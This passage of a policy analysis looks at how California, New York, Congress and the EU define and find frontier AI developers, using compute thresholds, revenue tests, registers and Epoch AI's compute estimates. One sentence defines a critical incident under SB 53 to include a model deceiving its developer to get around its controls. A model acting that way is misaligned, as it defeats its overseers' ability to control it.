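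Formal requests do little to help the AI Office find a provider it does not already suspect. According to Mondaq, Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models. It does not appear to let the Commission ask a cloud company which customers have used enough chips to exceed 10^25 operations. Amazon and Microsoft could receive requests about the models they provide themselves, but apparently not about models that other developers train in their data centers.

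## California's definition of a frontier developer and its use elsewhere

California's frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), has no equivalent of the EU notice. It defines the developers it covers, and each company must work out for itself whether it is one of them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Developers must publish certain documents and report serious incidents, but they don't have to register. New York has since adopted nearly the same definitions and added a registration step, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

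### The three definitions

SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in the 2023 federal order. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, at least that much computing power on it. The full text of the law is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws.

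A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Its affiliates include its parent company, its subsidiaries and any company under the same control. A frontier developer with ten employees would therefore count as large if it belonged to a retailer with revenue above that threshold.

A company becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Planning the run and reserving the chips are not enough, though an EU provider may have to notify the Commission at that stage. If a laboratory starts a run of 8 × 10^25 operations and decides halfway through to double it, it becomes a frontier developer when it changes its plan. Nobody outside would notice, because only the company knows what it intends. The status is permanent because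 it covers any company that "has trained" a frontier model, but a company can stop being a large frontier developer if its revenue falls.

Under SB 53, the operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law gives little more detail, while the European Commission's guidelines explain how to treat synthetic training data and failed experiments.

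The lack of detail could determine whether the law applies. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Four-fifths of the reinforcement learning operations are used to generate practice answers, which a program then scores. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. If the developer counts generating answers as running the model rather than training it, the total is only 8 × 10^25. Including those operations seems the more natural reading, since this kind of training can't happen without the answers, but a developer could argue otherwise.

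SB 53 is also not limited to companies in California or to models used there, and Morrison Foerster concludes that it may apply outside the state. The French developer near Oslo could therefore be a frontier developer under California law, although the state would struggle to enforce its rules against a company with no business there. Unlike New York's law, SB 53 does not exempt universities.

### How California would learn of a developer

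The most visible evidence that California's rules cover a developer is its frontier AI framework, the state's version of the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul. Large frontier developers must publish one on their websites and review it every year. They don't have to send the state a copy or a link, so officials have to know which websites to check. As with the Seoul signatories, a company without a framework may be breaking the rules or may not be covered by them.

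All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company, but it does not have to include the training compute. A model card, the description that many companies already publish with their models, is enough to comply, so a regulator can't tell from the card alone whether the law required it. A company that keeps its model for its own use does not have to publish a transparency report.

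SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The office can list the companies that file, which is the closest California comes to having a register. SB 53 exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't compare that list with their own.

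Frontier developers of any size must also tell the office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls counts without any injury, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company could train frontier models for years without such an incident, so the state might first hear from it after something had gone badly wrong. The office must review developers' incident reports and may review reports from the public.

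Employees could report a company much earlier. SB 53 protects staff who tell the attorney general or a federal authority that a frontier developer has violated the law, for example by failing to publish a framework. The new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training runs may know the operation count but not have that responsibility, although California's older whistleblower law still protects other employees. Frontier developers must tell covered staff about these rights, but a company that has wrongly decided it is not a frontier developer presumably won't, so its staff may not know there is anything to report.

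The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. Frontier developers with lower revenue, which the state is least likely to know about, face no penalty under this provision if they publish nothing, though other state laws might apply.

None of the required documents has to name a data center, a computing cluster or a cloud company, so California could know a lot about a developer without knowing where it trains its models.

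### Illinois and Utah

Illinois passed a frontier law, SB 315, in 2026, and its scope appears to be close to California's. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the federal FRONTIER Act, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the act's sponsors, calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "closely related". The Illinois law also requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. An auditor can see records that aren't public and could correct a wrong operation count, but a company that believes the law doesn't apply to it won't hire an auditor.

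A Utah bill, HB 286, used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It passed a House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

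### The FRONTIER Act

A federal draft bill proposed a revenue test similar to California's. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It defined a large frontier developer as a company that had trained a frontier model and earned at least $500 million a year. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies the draft would have covered.

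The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills. The one on frontier developers, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), defines them differently. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and California's rule on what to count, but the company must also pass two tests, measured together with its affiliates over the preceding 36 months.

| Category | Gross revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months |
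|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum |
| Large frontier developer | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

Spending includes whatever a company pays for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it. A company would check its category on the first day of every month, whereas California uses the previous year's revenue.

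The federal bill's definition shifts the heavier duties toward companies that spend a lot on AI. A start-up that earns $200 million a year and spends $800 million on AI would be a large frontier developer under the federal bill but not in California. An airline that earns $20 billion and trained one frontier model for $100 million would be large in California, but not under the federal bill unless it spent another $900 million on AI within the three years.

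The bill would also create the public register that California lacks. A large frontier developer would have to file a statement with a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, giving its names, its US offices, its main owners and three contacts. The statement would be due within 90 days of the developer first qualifying or within a year of the bill's enactment, whichever was later. The Commerce Department would publish a list of the companies that filed. The penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day. Companies in the lowest category would not have to register but would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents within 72 hours.

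Two details in the draft bill could leave companies out. Its definition of an affiliate refers to control "through an intermediary", so read literally, it does not cover a subsidiary that a company owns directly. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control. The bill also lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute, only Congress could extend the law to those developers.

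LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees when its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026. Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Neither committee appears to have voted on it. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

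The main dispute is over state law. The July version would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would leave more protective state laws in place, but the full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. It is unclear whether that version keeps the spending tests.

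Under the new version, somebody would have to decide whether a state law is more protective, a question raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). California's definition would make this hard to decide. SB 53 imposes its heavier duties on the airline, which the federal bill would not. But SB 53 doesn't impose them on the start-up, and it has no register.

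### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill based on a policy framework it published in June 2026, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes. The framework would cover a company only if it trained very large models and had either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. The draft bill is still private, and Congress has several rival proposals before it.

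Because Anthropic's criteria are joined by "or," they would cover a company that spends heavily but sells nothing. The FRONTIER Act requires both revenue and spending, so it would leave such a company out of its large category. But Anthropic's spending minimum of $1 billion in a single year is harder to reach than the Act's $1 billion over three years. A company that spends $400 million a year would reach the Act's minimum after two and a half years and would never reach Anthropic's.

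Anthropic also counts only revenue from AI, while California counts a company's total revenue. Anthropic's approach leaves out an airline with a small AI business, but AI revenue is harder to check. Total revenue is one line in a company's accounts, while AI revenue depends on how the company divides up the price of products such as office software that includes an AI assistant.

Anthropic has an interest in which developers the rules cover, since they would apply to it and its competitors. Anthropic's test would at least cover a well-funded rival that had not yet sold anything, which SB 53's revenue test would not.

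### Four invented developers

Four made-up companies show how the definitions differ in practice.

The incumbent is a technology company with revenue of $40 billion a year. It spends $6 billion a year on AI and has trained a model using 5 × 10^26 operations.

The laboratory has raised several billion dollars and has no customers. It spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research. It has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses that model only to speed up its own work.

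The modifier downloads an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It uses another 8 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning and sells the resulting model. It earns $700 million a year from AI and spends $200 million a year on AI development.

The small developer has 30 employees and revenue of $20 million. It trained a strong model with 8 × 10^24 operations, partly on answers from a larger company's model.

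| Developer | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | large frontier developer | very large frontier developer | covered | must notify |
| Laboratory | frontier developer, not large | frontier developer, probably not large | covered | probably not covered while it uses the model only for its own research |
| Modifier | not covered | unclear | unclear | must notify if it sells in the EU |
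| Small developer | not covered | not covered | not covered | no duty to notify, but the Commission could designate the model |

Every text covers the incumbent, which any regulator would have found anyway.

California requires the laboratory to report incidents, but not to publish a framework or send summaries. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report either, because it hasn't released its model. California could easily never learn that the laboratory exists. Under the FRONTIER Act, the laboratory would meet the spending test but apparently not the revenue test, so it would not be on the public register. However, the bill does not define gross revenue, and a court might count interest. If the laboratory kept $2 billion in the bank at 4%, it would receive $80 million in interest a year.

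*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the FRONTIER Act on the forum LessWrong, mentions the AI company SSI, which had a valuation of $32 billion and a website of about 320 words. A regulator could not tell from that website whether the company had started a training run above 10^26 operations.

California's definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power. The modifier itself used 8 × 10^25 operations, so it is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. If it had used 1.1 × 10^26, it would be a large frontier developer. The federal bill refers to an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, without specifying whose computing power counts. The modified model took 2.8 × 10^26 operations in all, so the bill might cover the modifier. It would still be in the lowest category, because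 $200 million a year comes to only $600 million over three years. Under the EU's guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider because it used more than a third of the original compute, so it must notify the Commission.

No American text covers small developers. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

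### Compute, spending or the company

All the American texts start with training compute. The best case for this is still Heim and Koessler's, that the figure is known early and hard to game. But they also wanted regulators to test the models above the threshold, and SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act omit that step when determining who is covered. Both therefore cover developers whose models are above the threshold but mediocre, with no EU-style procedure for contesting their duties, and exclude developers whose models are excellent but below it.

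Reinforcement learning makes it less certain that a developer will know a model's total compute in advance. A developer can release a model at 9 × 10^25 operations, keep training it on new tasks for months and then pass the threshold. The state laws count this additional compute, so the developer needs to keep a running total. The EU's guidelines expect providers to keep one, but SB 53 does not mention it.

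Distillation is harder to deal with, because SB 53 doesn't count a larger model's compute toward the total for a smaller model distilled from it. This matters less when one company trained both, because a large model above 10^26 operations already makes the company a frontier developer. Even then, the company's framework has to cover only its frontier models, which don't include the distilled one.

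The law doesn't apply at all when the larger model belongs to someone else, as in the small developer's case. Legislators could count the larger model's compute, but the small developer doesn't know that figure. Counting it would also affect many harmless projects whose training data include a few chatbot answers.

Developers can also improve results by allowing more compute each time someone uses the model, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best one. This does not add to training compute, so if two companies had identical models and one allowed a hundred times as much compute per question, that company would have a more capable product but the same legal status.

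The usual reply is that this computation costs money every time, so only rich companies can do it on a large scale, and a cloud company's bills would show it. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because each user decides how much computation to use and the original developer may never know.

Ball and Ramakrishnan see difficulties like these as a reason to stop basing the law on individual models. In their Carnegie Endowment paper, they argue that many of the risks arise from what a company does as a whole, including how it protects its models and uses them internally. They would therefore apply the law to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research. This would cover a company that split its compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning and answering questions, since all of it costs money. It would also exclude a university or start-up that happened to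 train one large model.

The FRONTIER Act's higher categories depend on spending, and it requires auditors to examine a developer's internal controls as well as its models. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, welcomed the prospect of insight into "labs-as-entities and their internal deployments", according to a collection of reactions on Capitol Releases.

One objection to a test based on companies is that it would cover businesses that spend heavily on AI but build nothing like a frontier model, such as a maker of self-driving cars that might spend $1 billion a year on research. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework avoid this by also requiring a very large model, but that brings back all the difficulties of counting compute. Spending is also hard to attribute. If a company buys $3 billion of chips and uses half of them to serve customers, it has to decide how much of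 the $3 billion counts as development.

The more serious objection is that a company with little money might build a dangerous model. Neither a spending test nor a compute threshold would cover that company. Adding a revenue test doesn't help, because revenue measures whether a company can afford to comply and has little to do with what its model can do. A capability test would be the most direct solution, but a regulator can test only the models it knows about.

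Financial data is still more useful than compute for finding developers in the first place. Listed companies publish their revenue, and a laboratory that raises several billion dollars usually makes the news, but hardly anyone outside a company knows its operation count. A regulator could list candidates from financial records and then ask each one how much compute it has used. The laboratory would be on that list, and the modifier probably would too, at $700 million a year. SB 53 does not assign any California agency to make such a list.

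By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the three definitions, though the department cannot change them itself. It has to consider how early a company can tell that it is covered, how simple it is to determine this, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer. Outsiders can easily verify revenue for listed companies but not for private ones, and training compute is hard for them to verify in either case.

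## New York's register of large frontier developers

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definition of a large frontier developer, but Section 1428 adds a public register, which California lacks. A large frontier developer will not be allowed to build, offer or run a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of running the act. Developers will file the statements with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the state's Department of Financial Services.

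### What a company must file

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) reproduces the full section, which requires a company to list every name it does business under, the addresses of its main office and each New York office, and three people the state can contact.

The developer must also list its owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the list covers everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, or did in the previous five years. If it is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more. A laboratory inside a listed technology group would probably name only its parent company. A private laboratory's list could reveal more, because cloud companies have invested in some of the laboratories that rent from them. The ownership list is the closest the statement comes to showing where a company trains its models, but a developer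 can rent from a company that owns no stake in it.

Section 1428 does not require the statement to cover training. A company does not have to name its models, clusters, data centers or cloud providers, or report how much compute it used. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the frontier model changes. Starting a new training run does not change anything in the statement, so a company could register in December 2026 and train three more frontier models before its next renewal.

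The rule on transfers also leaves a gap. A company that sells a frontier model has to renew its statement, but the statement does not name the model. A company that buys a finished model and runs it in New York may not have to file anything, and so could stay off the register, because only someone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one is a frontier developer.

DIGIT could probably close some of these gaps without a new law, for example by adding a question about compute or data centers to the statement. The statement must contain whatever information the office requires, and Section 1429 lets the office make rules and consider further reporting requirements. According to the National Law Review's guide, a company currently sets up access to the portal, confirms that the person filing may act for it, and submits the statement. The guide mentions no question about compute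 or data centers.

The office may learn more from the summaries that New York, like California, requires large frontier developers to file of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The department's guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April. The office could learn about unreleased models from these summaries, but they are exempt from the state's public records law.

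DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list must omit their contact details, but the act's wording seems to allow DIGIT to publish their offices and owners. The act sets no date for the first list and no schedule for updating it.

Large frontier developers pay for all this "in pro rata shares", though the act does not specify how to calculate them. If the office cost $6 million a year and split the bill equally, eight companies would pay $750,000 each, while nine would pay about $667,000 each. Finding a ninth company would therefore save each of the other eight about $83,000 a year. That is a small sum for companies of this size, but it gives them a reason to report an unregistered competitor.

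### Who dropped out before the law took effect

The legislature passed the original bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced the whole text and changed who the law covered.

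Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the December version counted a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if it had similar capabilities and cost more than $5 million. The duties applied to any "large developer", a company that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The March version dropped the cost tests and the distillation clause and added the $500 million revenue test.

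The March text most clearly excludes from the register developers that spend heavily but sell nothing. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, the hypothetical laboratory that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations would have spent about $210 million, which would have made it a large developer under the December text. Under the March text it is an ordinary frontier developer, which must report serious incidents but does not have to register.

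The loss of the distillation clause has a limited effect on finding developers, because the clause mainly extended big companies' duties to their smaller distilled models. Under the March text, a company's safety framework can leave those models out. At the same prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the clause could have covered the small developer's model in the earlier example, which used 8 × 10^24. But that developer's total spending would have been far below $100 million. A company that made only distilled models would have needed about 20 of them at the $5 million minimum to become a large developer.

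The March version also brought in some companies by dropping the $100 million training-cost test and keeping the threshold of 10^26 operations. At 2024 prices, a model could use 1.4 × 10^26 operations before its training cost reached $100 million. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, that figure would have risen to about 2.9 × 10^26 by 2026 and continued to rise. A retailer with revenue of $10 billion that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $84 million would not have been covered under the December text, but must now register if the model has a connection to New York.

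Revenue is also easier for the state to check than the cost of a training run, so the amendments made the register easier to verify. But they removed the developers the state was least likely to learn about in other ways.

The exemption for universities also changed. A second Mondaq article, from December, said it covered academic research only if the university did not later transfer its intellectual property rights to a commercial company. The March text has no such condition, so a university in New York could train a frontier model as research and sell it to a company, and apparently neither would have to register. The exemption covers only accredited institutions in New York, such as Columbia, so MIT could not use it.

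### The office and its portal

DIGIT is very new, and Hochul announced its first full-time employee on 21 September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The new employee, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, and will be deputy director. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that staff elsewhere in the department were already working on the act and that more full-time employees would join in the following weeks and months.

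The portal opened on 10 November, which gave companies just over seven weeks to register. Companies must register by 1 January 2027 if their 2026 revenue exceeded $500 million, so a company close to that threshold has to decide before closing its accounts whether to register.

A second team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, will handle the larger penalties. Attorney General Letitia James announced it on 17 November. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) says Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office, will lead it. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the unit was still hiring attorneys in late November. The unit will also work on chatbots, data privacy and online scams, so finding unregistered developers will be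 a small part of its job.

As of early December 2026, no list of registered companies appears to be public, and it is unclear whether any company has registered. New York's duty to publish begins on 1 January with the rest of Section 1428, so the state is not late. The European Commission, however, is late in publishing its list of systemic-risk models.

### Finding a company that does not register

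DIGIT can fine an unregistered company $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, and collect the assessments it should have paid. A year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would make the fine ten times as large.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a required document. It is unclear whether the disclosure statement is one of those documents, but a company that ignored the register would probably also have ignored the quarterly summaries, which clearly are. Section 1428 bans operating without a statement, but the only consequences it sets out are financial. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law, which might allow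 the state to enforce the ban itself.

The state cannot use any of these penalties until it knows about the company. The act does not direct DIGIT to search for unregistered developers, and it gives the office no explicit power to demand records from cloud companies or data center owners. However, the office has several possible sources of leads.

The easiest way to find developers missing from the register is to check the documents that companies publish. A company with a safety framework on its website and no entry on the register either belongs there or can quickly explain why not. DIGIT could also compare its list with the companies that send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, if California agreed to share their names. The definitions are nearly identical, so the two lists should nearly match, and DIGIT could write to a company about any difference. The comparison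 would not reveal a company that had wrongly concluded that its model was below 10^26 operations, because that company would be missing from both lists.

Employees are probably a better source of information about developers missing from the register. In September the attorney general's office issued an alert asking people who work in AI to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity, and it has a portal for them. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labor law protects employees who report violations. Members of the public can also report suspected safety incidents to DIGIT. A report about an unregistered developer would alert the office to it, but only after something had gone wrong.

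The state could also commission its own count. According to Infobae, a new research center at Binghamton University, funded with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. Its staff might be able to estimate which companies had passed 10^26 operations, but the announced plans do not include this.

These sources would be little help in identifying a company that did not release its model. For example, a Manhattan trading firm with $2 billion in revenue would have to register and publish a framework if it trained a general-purpose model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations on rented chips, even if it used the model only for its own research. If the firm did not register or publish a framework, the public would have no product or model card from which to learn about the model. The firm's cloud provider would know how many chips it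 had rented, but the act does not require the provider to tell DIGIT.

### Developers outside New York

The act covers a frontier model if any part of building, deploying or operating it happens in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment.

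A Texas developer that sells access to customers in Brooklyn would therefore have to register if it met the size tests. The French developer that trains its model near Oslo would also have to register, although New York would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. A developer that sold nothing in New York could still be covered if some of its researchers worked in an office there, since it would be developing the model partly in the state. A developer that rented a cluster in Buffalo for part of a training run would probably be covered too.

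The location of a cluster can therefore decide whether the act applies, yet the disclosure statement does not have to include it. This may not come up often, because Hochul signed an executive order in July 2026 that stopped construction of large data centers in the state for a year. Most companies on the register will probably be there because they have customers or staff in New York.

The word "operating" is harder to apply, because the act does not define it. If a New Yorker downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a computer in Albany, the model is operating in the state, and the act as a whole might apply to it. But the register depends on the developer's own actions, since section 1428 covers a developer that itself develops, deploys or operates the model in New York. The state could argue that offering a model for download worldwide also makes it available in New York, but no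 court has had to decide this.

A large company would find it hard to avoid New York altogether. It could refuse customers with New York addresses, but it would also have to stop customers elsewhere from building its model into products that New Yorkers use.

### The federal threat

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order called for a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. After Hochul signed the act, the consultancy ML Strategies wrote that there was no public sign yet that the task force had targeted a state law. The administration has not softened its position, and in September 2026 a White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy.

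An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the act conflicted with federal law or the Constitution, for example by placing too heavy a burden on trade between states. The register is probably harder to challenge than the rest of the act, since states routinely make businesses file their names, addresses and owners. It is likely most vulnerable where it covers companies with little connection to New York.

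Congress could override the act directly. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the new majorities in Congress have promised to legislate on AI, and describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard for reporting on safety and critical incidents. It is unclear whether the limits on state law in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would apply to a register of names and owners.

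If Congress created a federal register and left New York's in place, companies might have to file with both. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT accept reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule, but only for safety incidents. The two lists would also differ, since the airline in the earlier example would appear only on New York's list and the start-up only on the federal one.

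## Independent counts of large models and data centers

Once New York publishes its register, anyone will be able to compare it with independent lists. The most extensive come from Epoch AI, which estimates how much compute went into each notable model and catalogs the data centers that house the chips.

Outsiders usually know who developed a model but have to guess its operation count. They can measure a data center fairly well but often don't know who is using it.

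### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers occasionally publish the number of operations used to train a model. When they don't, outsiders can best estimate it from the model's size and the amount of data it learned from. Running a language model on one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from the token takes another four, so Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the total as about 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

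If a developer describes its hardware instead, outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the training time. A cloud company could do the same from a customer's bill. OpenAI said that training ImageGPT, an image model, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip with a top speed of 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second. At 30% of that speed, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 operations. Large runs typically reach 30–50% of top speed, so an unknown utilization rate adds only a modest error if the chips and training time are known.

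Often neither is known, and Epoch AI then estimates compute from test scores. Using models whose compute is known, it fits a curve relating compute to the score on each test, then reads off the compute that a new model's scores would imply. To check the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated the compute of each from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is under the EU's threshold, but the estimate from the curves was 1.5 × 10^25, which is over it. One of Meta's Llama 3 models took 6.3 × 10^24, and the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25.

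The method also tends to overstate the compute of newer models, because developers keep getting better results from the same number of operations. Epoch AI doesn't use it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training alone would predict.

Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute by how far off they might be. "Confident" means within a factor of three, "likely" within a factor of ten, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31, each with 90% confidence. For a "confident" estimate of 10^26, the true value could therefore be anywhere from about 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26. An outsider would need a "confident" estimate of at least 3 × 10^26 to be fairly sure that a model passed New York's threshold.

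Epoch AI and the state laws also count training compute differently. Epoch AI's main figure covers pre-training and any earlier model the developer built on, with fine-tuning in a separate column. The state laws also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that Epoch AI puts at 8 × 10^25 could therefore be over the legal threshold even if the estimate is exactly right.

### How many models are over each threshold

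In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated at 10^25 operations or more. To find them, it reviewed recent releases from seven companies with enough chips for large runs, top-scoring models on public leaderboards (including some focused on China), and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

The 33 models came from 12 developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Nine of the 12 had signed the Seoul commitments. The other three were ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco, the Saudi oil company. Epoch AI estimated that Aramco's Metabrain model took 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train. The hosts of an AI summit would be unlikely to think of inviting Aramco, but a search of leaderboards and model catalogs can still find it.

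Only two of the 33 models had estimates above 10^26. xAI's Grok-3 was well over the threshold at 4.6 × 10^26, a high-precision estimate. Claude Opus 4 was estimated at 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch AI called that figure speculative and thought the true one was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. On this evidence, nobody outside Anthropic could say whether Claude Opus 4 would count as a frontier model under California's definition.

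Many of the other estimates on the list are also uncertain. Epoch AI rated nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. It took the figure directly from the developer's announcement for only one model, Inflection-2. It also named 22 models that it believed were under 10^25 but could not confidently rule out. If all 22 were over 10^25, the count would be 55.

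Outsiders have less information to work with every year. Even for 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable models that did not build on an earlier one. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that several of the most resource-intensive recent systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, came out without parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations, which are the inputs to the two better estimation methods. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. Stanford HAI calls the entire industry "systemically opaque" on training compute.

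The effect may already be visible at the top of the list. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. It also estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows roughly fivefold a year. On that trend, a developer should have passed 2 × 10^27 operations by the summer of 2026. Developers may have slowed down, or moved compute into reinforcement learning and research, but I expect that some of the missing growth did happen and outsiders can't see it.

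Counts like these also miss models that their developers never release, such as the one the hypothetical trading firm kept for its own research.

### Forecasts to 2028

Legislators who set a fixed threshold need to know how many models will eventually cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts this number from the 2017 to 2023 entries in Epoch AI's database of notable models. It leaves out 2024 because the data for that year were probably still incomplete.

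They first project the total compute that the world will use for AI, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They got that rate by weighting a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, and they admit that the weighting is subjective. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen in the past, when about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. Finally, they draw models at random from each size band until the models use up that band's compute, and repeat the process 1,000 times.

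| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
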